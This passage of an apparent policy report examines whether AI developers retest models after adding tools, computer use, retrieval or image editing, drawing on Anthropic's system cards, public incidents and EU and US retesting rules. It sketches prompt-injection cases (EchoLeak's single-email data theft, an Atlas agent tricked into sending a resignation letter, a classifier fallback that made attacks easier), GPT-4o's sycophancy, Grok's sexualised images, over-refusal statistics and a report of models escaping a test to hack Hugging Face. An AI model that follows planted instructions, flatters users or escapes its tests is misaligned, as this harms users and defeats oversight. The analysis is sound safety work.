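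The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, each attacked 200 times, so a single scenario in which every attempt succeeded would produce a rate of 7.14 per cent. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack is therefore a useful check, and it rose from one to seven. If the scenario broken in the first model was also broken in the second, six scenarios were newly broken and none were fixed, a split that would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The results without reasoning and those with safeguards point the same way, so the regression was probably real.

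The browser result may overstate Opus 4.8's resistance to attacks, because testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on the other models. This puts Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage, and Anthropic says the test may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

In July, Anthropic described Opus 5's computer-use score as a large improvement over Opus 4.8. The new card's table leaves out Opus 4.7, so readers cannot see that Opus 5 had only returned to the level of that model, released two versions earlier. Opus 5 did improve on both earlier models in coding and browser use.

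Anthropic's scores also change when the test changes. In the July card, Opus 5 refused 89.0 per cent of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists Opus 5 at 83.6 per cent, a difference Anthropic attributes to updates to the evaluation. The new model refused 90.3 per cent, which is nearly 7 points above Opus 5's rerun score but only about 1 point above its July score.

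The September card also corrects an error. A default setting had changed, so Gray Swan labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" when the models were reasoning. An error like this can invalidate a comparison even when the developer keeps every test case the same.

### A safeguard that made attacks easier

The September card also documents a regression caused by adding a safeguard. When a request triggers one of Fable's cybersecurity or biology classifiers, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer in Fable's place. Opus 4.8 is much easier to redirect with hidden instructions, and the coding tests often triggered the cybersecurity classifier.

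Anthropic had run the same coding attacks in July without this fallback. The table compares the two sets of results, again with reasoning on and without the probes that screen incoming text for injections. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the table uses Mythos 5 as the version without the fallback.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, July (%) | Attacks that succeed, September (%) | Answered by Opus 4.8 in September (%) |
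|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 0.45 | 9.70 | 99 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56 | 2.68 | 57 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0 |

Sonnet 5 works as a control because it never handed a request to Opus 4.8. Its score did not change, so a harder test cannot explain the rise in the other two. With the probes on, the rate for the shared weights was still about six times as high under fallback (2.42 per cent compared with 0.41 per cent).

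Fable 5.1 had the same problem, with attacks succeeding 9.26 per cent of the time. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95 per cent of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 369 were not a random sample, because they had not triggered a classifier, but the pattern held in a later test with a stronger attacker. That attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts, always through a reply from Opus 4.8 and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

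Anthropic reports all this and says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Its summary is more positive, describing Fable 5.1 as its most robust Fable model to date, which is correct if the baseline is Fable 5 with the same fallback. A developer would have missed the regression by testing only the bare model or by using only Gray Swan's public-competition attacks, on which replies from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 were about equally safe.

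Anthropic's wider alignment tests, which look for deception, recklessness and similar behaviour, might not catch a problem like this either. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic explicitly excluded differences caused by changes to its apps or to safeguards outside the model. For Opus 5, it said such differences were not its focus, though it reported some results with the fallback. An extension made entirely in the app could therefore reach users without a new alignment assessment.

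The app a model runs in can greatly affect how safely it responds. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time without a system prompt, which is how an outside developer might run it. It did so 94 per cent of the time in Anthropic's own chat service, which uses a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the model may not get the higher rate.

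### The five answers compared

The table applies the five questions to Anthropic's two extensions and to two of its 2026 cards. "Not reported" means Anthropic published nothing on the point in that document, though it may have run the tests.

| Release | Report | Baseline | Old tests rerun | New tests | Worsened results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 2024 | Addendum | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes, without rates | Yes, without comment |
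| Browser pilot, 2025 | Blog post | Computer-use feature | Not reported | Yes | Yes, before new safeguards |
| Browser general release, 2026 | Blog post | Opus 4.5 | One, then retired | Yes | None against the baseline |
| Opus 4.8, 2026 | System card | Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, 2026 | System card | Fable 5 | Largely | Yes | Yes |

Google, Meta and xAI are missing because the evidence here does not answer most of the questions about them. Their absence does not mean that they skipped the tests.

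Google released computer use in October 2025 as a specialised model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* gives results on three benchmarks that measure how well the model completes web and phone tasks. A companion document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), describes the prompts and environments, because scores depend heavily on both. Safety scores also depend heavily on them, so the same detail would be just as useful there.

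Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* names three safety risks: deliberate misuse, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injections and scams on the web. Google says it trained the model to deal with all three and gave developers controls over risky actions. This description doesn't include how often the training succeeds.

The feature has since moved into Google's general models. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, gives an example that runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The guide also describes a scanner that checks screenshots for hidden instructions, which developers have to switch on. Results from a test with the scanner on would not apply to a product whose developer had left it off.

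In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it planned to publish one detailed technical report for each model family and might update the shorter model cards as a model improved. Under such a policy, an extension released between two technical reports may get only a card. If Google updates that card in place, readers need the old version to see what has changed. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google disclosed that automated safety scores were lower than the previous model's.

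When Meta added vision to Llama 3.1 in 2024 and released the result as Llama 3.2, it kept the language model's weights frozen while training the parts that handle images. Earlier test results for text-only prompts therefore still applied.

In a July 2026 card, Anthropic published Gray Swan's results for Muse Spark, one of Meta's newer Muse models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic but well above Opus 5's 2.0 per cent. Gray Swan tested Muse Spark through its public service, which may have included extra safeguards, and there is no result for an earlier version of the model to serve as a baseline. The figure also does not replace a test of the Muse agent, which has its own tools and permissions.

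This report has no comparable figure for xAI's image and agent functions. It is also unclear whether xAI reran its older tests before adding those functions to its Grok models, which matters because Grok's image editing later led to harm.

### How much developers should disclose

A short report can be reasonable, because the change may be small or the company may have run thorough tests that it did not publish. Anthropic gave some of its reasons for leaving things out when it asked another Claude model to check the alignment section of the Opus 4.8 card against internal discussions. It did not want to reveal commercially sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not yet support.

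The worry about misuse is serious. Anyone who reads the September card learns that coding requests that look like hacking often go to an older model that is easier to redirect, and an attacker could use this information. But customers can use it too, for instance by keeping the probes on, and outside researchers can check whether a later version fixes the problem. Anthropic also explained the weakness without publishing the attacks.

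When a company doesn't say whether it tested an extension, readers can't tell if it skipped testing or tested privately. For example, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public, MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, cites Anthropic's addendum under safety evaluations but lists only "Unknown" under notable methods for preventing harm.

Companies also have a selfish reason to say little, since critics can quote the rates they publish. Anthropic disclosed the 11.2 per cent figure that Willison quoted and the results in which Mowshowitz saw backsliding. Commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse are good reasons to withhold attack texts and the details of safeguards. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a list of the old tests that the company reran with the new tool connected, because that list would help an attacker little.

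## Incidents and outside monitoring after extensions

A company's safety report covers what its testers tried before release. Later failures can reveal what the testers missed, but a failure that follows an extension was not necessarily caused by it. The model may have behaved the same way before the extension, or something else may have changed at the same time.

To attribute an incident to an extension, an investigator needs evidence that the failure appeared after a change with a known date, that it would not have happened without the added component, and that such failures are absent or rarer without the component, either before it was added or after it was removed. The third condition is met automatically when the failure requires an ability the model did not have before.

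| Case | What changed | Known date | Depends on the change | Rarer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's offensive posts, July 2025 | Old instructions came back into use | Yes | Yes, by experiment | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Several training changes at once | Yes | On the whole update, not on any one part | Yes |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Image editing on X | Roughly | Yes | Probably, but publicity also grew |
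| Attacks on the Atlas browser agent, 2025 | Control of a browser | Product launch | Yes | Follows from the new ability |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Retrieval from company mail and files | No | Yes | Follows from the new ability |

The image-editing case is the clearest example of an extension that led to widespread harm. The evidence about cause is strongest for the July 2025 case, although xAI had not added a component to Grok in that case.

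### Updates with a known date

Grok has a public account on the social network X that replies to users who mention it. In July 2025 the account made a series of offensive posts, including some in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back instructions xAI had stopped using, and that these changed how the account interpreted people's posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account to fix it.

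xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it blamed three passages in the old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. This is strong evidence, although xAI was investigating itself and outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

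Replaying a sample of ordinary posts through the updated account before release would probably have caught the problem, since xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning. Testing the model with xAI's intended instructions would have missed the fault, because the software was supplying different ones.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users, and the problem had no single cause. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million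 people use ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. It particularly suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

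Restoring the old version showed that the update as a whole was responsible, but not how much memory contributed.

OpenAI had tested the combined update before release. The results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to get good ratings.

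Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call". Its staff had discussed sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI could have tested for this by giving the old and new versions the same conversations, in which a user proposes something unwise, and counting how often each approved. After the incident, it began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch.

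Smaller regressions are harder to find even when users complain. Anthropic traced a spring 2026 decline in Claude Code's quality, though not its safety, to three changes: a different default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and an instruction to write less. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

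InfoQ (2026) gives several reasons. Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality. In an independent audit of 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found a shift from researching a problem first to editing code first. A 3 per cent drop in safety could escape detection in the same way. Users might also take longer to notice it, because most rarely make harmful requests.

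### Grok's image editing

Around the end of 2025, X users gained a feature for editing photos with Grok. SpaceDaily quotes requests as simple as "put her in a bikini". Many users asked Grok to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. Grok's account then posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January. They estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that also covered men and children, and classed about 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing for sampling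 error alone, the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

It is harder to measure how much the feature contributed. Grok had produced 311,762 images in the previous nine days, so its output rose about fourteenfold. But the rise began when Elon Musk, who owns X, posted Grok-made pictures, including one of himself in a bikini. The earlier total also covers all images, so it cannot show whether the sexualised share rose.

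The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok, and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, according to Computer Weekly. Six of those eight days came before Musk's posts, which suggests that the problem had already started, although the last two days may have supplied much of the sample. Most likely, the feature made the abuse easy and the publicity greatly increased it. The publicity does little to excuse the lack of safeguards, since developers should expect a new feature to attract attention.

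On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later it said it would stop anyone using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then stopped responding to most bikini requests but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website, as Conger and colleagues also found. A developer who retested only the word "bikini" on X would have concluded that the fix had worked.

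A basic test before release would very likely have exposed the original failure. Testers could have used photographs of consenting adults and the plain requests that users later made, without any jailbreak. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account included an admission of "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence of what its developer tested.

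Regulators may be able to find out whether engineers tested the Grok feature. When Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation in January, it asked whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with a narrower focus on illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar inquiry, which had not produced a decision by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that X should have covered Grok in its three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned it. Engineers could still have tested the feature without X mentioning the tests in those reports.

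### Hidden instructions in mail and web pages

EchoLeak and the Atlas attacks are vulnerabilities that researchers showed could be exploited, but there is no evidence that either harmed anyone. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that uses retrieval to search a company's mail and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could extract company data by sending one email, which the victim did not need to click on. The researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

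The attack depended on retrieval, which could bring an outsider's email and the company's private files into the same input. But none of these accounts compares Copilot before and after it gained retrieval, so EchoLeak is evidence that retrieval creates a risk, but not evidence of a safety regression. EchoLeak also relied on planted instructions, whereas ordinary documents weakened refusals in the retrieval experiments.

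A simple pre-release test with a malicious email might well have missed the EchoLeak attack. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that it combined several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. Finding it required skilled testers with time to combine those weaknesses. But once Microsoft knew about EchoLeak, it could add the attack to a regression suite and rerun it after every change to retrieval.

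Fixing one vulnerability does not rule out others. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes a flaw that the security company Varonis found in two versions of Copilot. A specially made link could run a prompt without the user's consent, take data from connected applications and tamper with the assistant's memory. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026.

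Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a model to attack this agent. The attacker could try an idea on a simulated copy of the agent, read the copy's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before using it. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

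In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

OpenAI's human testing was not enough. The company could have found at least some of these weaknesses before launch if the automated attacker had been ready, though even this improved test could not cover every later attack. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) reports that outside researchers got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Anthropic's Claude, to leak login details. This result shows that a weakness remained, but without comparable success rates it cannot show whether Atlas had become easier or harder to attack.

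Developers also need to test what happens when a user turns an extension off. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* records a complaint by the product founder Claire Vo about Instinct, a personal assistant. Three hours after she disconnected her Google account, the assistant summarised her emails. It had kept copies, all from before the disconnection, so the incident does not show that it still had access to her account. The record rests on one user's report, but a tester could check for the same problem in minutes by connecting an account, disconnecting it and asking for a summary.

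### Failures that nobody records

Incident reports cannot show how often extensions go wrong, because people rarely write about a new tool that works as intended and no public list counts every extension. Five known failures would be 10 per cent of 50 extensions but 0.1 per cent of 5,000, and both figures would leave out failures nobody noticed.

Public failures are easier to count than private ones. Journalists could collect Grok's images from X because the account posted them publicly, while users of the app and website could make sexual images in private. Security researchers probably also spend more time on well-known products, so a list of incidents may reflect where people looked as much as which products are unsafe.

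Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it classed as critical until months after they happened. A legal duty to report incidents can shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but the developer still has to notice the failure first.

### Tracking refusals from outside

Regular outside testing avoids some of this selection because the testers choose their prompts in advance and record the results even when nothing changes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does this with its BioTIER benchmark. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that 15 experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and agreed on them over three rounds.

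*BioTIER* (2026) sorts its prompts into three tiers. The highest-risk tier has 249 prompts that models should refuse for everyone. The middle tier covers research that could be misused but that verified scientists may need. The lowest tier covers harmless biology, including some questions close to the boundary. The refuse score is the share of prompts in the two riskier tiers that a model refuses, and the permit score is the share of the lowest tier that it answers. Compliance with the riskier prompts varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models.

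*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes repeated runs between 6 October and early November 2026. Most models' scores barely changed, but the permit score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 37.3 per cent on 29 October to 56.7 per cent on 5 November, while its refuse score stayed near 99 per cent. Both permit scores would be consistent with a set of 150 prompts, of which the model answered 56 on 29 October and 85 on 5 November. If the set is that size, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, even treating the two runs as separate samples.

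Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent, while its permit score rose slightly within a range of about 97 to 99 per cent. One measure of how well a model tells hazardous prompts from harmless ones is the share of hazardous prompts it refused minus the share of harmless prompts it did not answer. On this measure, Opus 5.5 improved from about 0.36 to 0.56, while Grok 4.7 got slightly worse, falling from about 0.86 to 0.79. Opus 5.5 still turned away far more legitimate questions than Grok 4.7.

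*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) used the same kind of measure on 141 biology prompts. Grok 4.20 was best at separating risky prompts from harmless ones, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Nine of 18 models gave hedged but partly helpful answers to the riskiest prompts. A monitor that records only whether a model refused would show no change if those answers gradually became more complete.

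#### Why tracking cannot identify the cause

SecureBio traced the changes in both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks at the API level, where the provider's software stops a request instead of letting the model answer it. It had seen the same thing earlier with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refuse score rose from 46 to 74 per cent as blocks replaced nearly all the model's written refusals. This suggests that the safeguards changed rather than the models' weights.

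Outside testers cannot tell from scores alone why a model's filter layer changed. Grok's provider might have loosened a filter on purpose, retrained it or introduced a fault, and the scores would be similar in each case. For Opus 5.5 there is a likely reason, since Anthropic said in early November that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives. But outsiders cannot confirm that reason by restoring the old filter and keeping everything else the same. xAI could run that kind of experiment on Grok's instructions in July 2025 because it controlled the whole system.

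A filter can hide a regression in the model behind it, as in developers' own tests, but outside testers cannot switch the filter off. BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues (2026), tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biological research tasks. Providers' filters caused most of the refusals, before the agent began reasoning about the task.

Stable BioTIER scores are therefore good evidence that a service still handles these biology questions similarly, but weak evidence about an extension. The prompts would not have exposed Grok's image editing or the attacks on Copilot and Atlas. To monitor an extension, outside testers would need to send the same prompts with the new component on and with it off, starting before its release where possible. If the score changed only when the component was on, that would be evidence that the component caused the change, even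 if the testers did not know how the developer had built it.

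## Rules that say when a changed model must be tested again

Outside testers can usually try an extension only after its developer has released it, so any earlier testing is up to the developer. The European Union and three US states now have rules on when developers of the most powerful models must reassess a changed model or publish a report on it.

### The EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models' unusual abilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that don't sign must show by other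 means that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter.

Companies that sign agree to two levels of reassessment. Measure 1.2 covers lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that each company chooses in advance. The company can define the trigger points by time, training compute or new affordances, meaning things the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using a tool. If the results are worrying, the company widens its assessment or carries out a full one. In a full assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It can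 reuse any earlier work that still applies.

The trigger points in Measure 1.2 are only examples, so a company could base its own on time and compute alone and never schedule a test for a new tool. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

Measure 7.6 applies more directly to extensions. Before release, each company writes a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, such as from further training, additional tools or more computation per answer. Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If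 the change is deliberate, the company must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version.

For the full assessment, testers must test the model with tools and surrounding software that match what the company expects users to have, so a company could not assess a mailbox assistant in plain chat alone.

The AI Office does not have to approve the change. The company normally sends the office an updated report within five business days of its internal sign-off, but if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, it can take up to 15 business days longer. The changed model can therefore reach users before the AI Office has read the full report.

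The Code also leaves out much of what a regression suite measures. Every company that signs must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material appear only in a longer list of examples that companies consult when looking for other risks. Those other risks count only if they are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. xAI, which signed this chapter in 2025, could have argued that the Code did not require it to assess Grok's image editing. The Code probably also doesn't cover an assistant that becomes more willing to write threatening letters.

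### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A company can avoid some of this work by showing that a version of its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The reference model must have undergone a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Because these comparisons are between individual versions, a company could use a released model without mailbox access as the reference for the same model with mailbox access.

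Appendix 2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* sets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new version scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

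If the version qualifies, the company does not have to have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk, give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release, or publish a summary of its report. Outsiders would then have little chance of discovering that the company was wrong.

This is a reasonable way to treat a smaller or weaker copy of a model, because qualified evaluators are scarce. It works less well for extensions, because the benchmarks measure capabilities and a safety regression often changes which requests a model refuses. For example, adding vision to Llama-2 greatly weakened its refusals but left its average capability score unchanged. Even if the Code had applied to a model that small, the benchmark condition might not have revealed the problem.

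The third condition covers tendencies, but a company that has not tested refusals with the new component may be unaware of any difference. The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty, and it can't easily claim that weaker refusals were unforeseeable, because so many experiments have found them. Still, the Code would work better if a company had to rerun its refusal tests on the extended version before using this route.

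### Substantial modification and the compute test

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a provider makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

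An ordinary email assistant would not usually count as high-risk, but it might if an employer used it to rank job applicants. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

The Commission has a different test for third parties who modify a general-purpose model. They take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the test doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later work on the model always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The original provider therefore remains responsible for an extended model, even if the extension used very little compute.

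Very few modifications by third parties will take a third of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. The compute needed to train a given model grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The 100 harmless examples that badly weakened Llama 3's refusals would have totaled well under a million tokens, even with several passes over the data. Connecting a tool uses no training compute.

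The Commission wanted a high threshold so that most developers could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. That is a good reason to spare them heavy paperwork, but the amount of compute used to change a model is a very poor indicator of whether it still refuses harmful requests. Even modifiers above the threshold have limited duties. The Commission says they must document their changes and the new training data, but not the whole model.

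In principle, the test could also cover changes below the one-third compute threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes that figure as a rule of thumb for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ treats it more like a fixed threshold. But the FAQ also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a modifier who makes a dangerous change that uses little compute cannot be sure of avoiding a provider's duties.

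### Enforcement in Europe

Providers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the original provider's later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle, a company could argue that an old model keeps the later deadline even after the company adds a new tool to it. This loophole matters less as developers replace their older models.

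The AI Office has started to use its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). These steps do not settle when an extension counts as a material change.

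Checking companies' answers to that question will take staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies' own criteria still partly determine what compliance means. Companies don't have to disclose certain judgements as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing, and the paper proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. This criticism is too strong if applied to retesting triggers, because companies that sign the Code must describe and justify those to the AI Office. But the public may see only a summary, so outsiders would still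 struggle to learn which extensions a company considered too minor to assess.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

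The duty under California's frontier model law is mainly to disclose information, not to test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card containing the required information is enough to meet it. The law firm ZwillGen lists the basic contents, which include intended uses and the kinds of output a model supports. Adding an image adapter that lets a model accept photographs but not produce them would not change the output entry.

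Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could set a high threshold for such changes and comply with the law without publishing anything about a new email connector.

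#### The dispute over OpenAI's reports

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI said it would assign each new model a tier in every category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

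OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It points to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did assess the models, and says the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The complaint seems strong on one point, since the cards do not list the tiers that the policy describes. But OpenAI may have assigned them privately, and it did publish many tests of whether Astra stays within its permissions. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so bad publicity may encourage compliance more than the fine does.

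The case shows how the law would work for an extension of a released model, although none of the three disputed releases was one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told the reporters, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Critics can hold a developer to its own definition of a substantial modification, but SB 53 gives them little basis for arguing that the definition is too narrow.

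*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed these frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify them. More detailed frameworks would help with extensions, because an official can check whether a company followed a rule such as "retest whenever the model gains a tool that can send messages" much more easily than whether it kept a promise to reassess significant changes. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, after its models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

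New York and Illinois have followed California with approaches that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe as similar to SB 53, so companies' own frameworks are likely to matter there too. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is planned to take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument against writing a list of dangerous tools into a statute, since the list would soon be out of date, but a weaker one against requiring each company to publish and maintain its own list.

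### The developers' own frameworks

These laws leave much to companies' discretion, so the triggers for retesting in companies' voluntary frameworks matter more. The best-known versions are from 2025 and early 2026, and companies revise them often.

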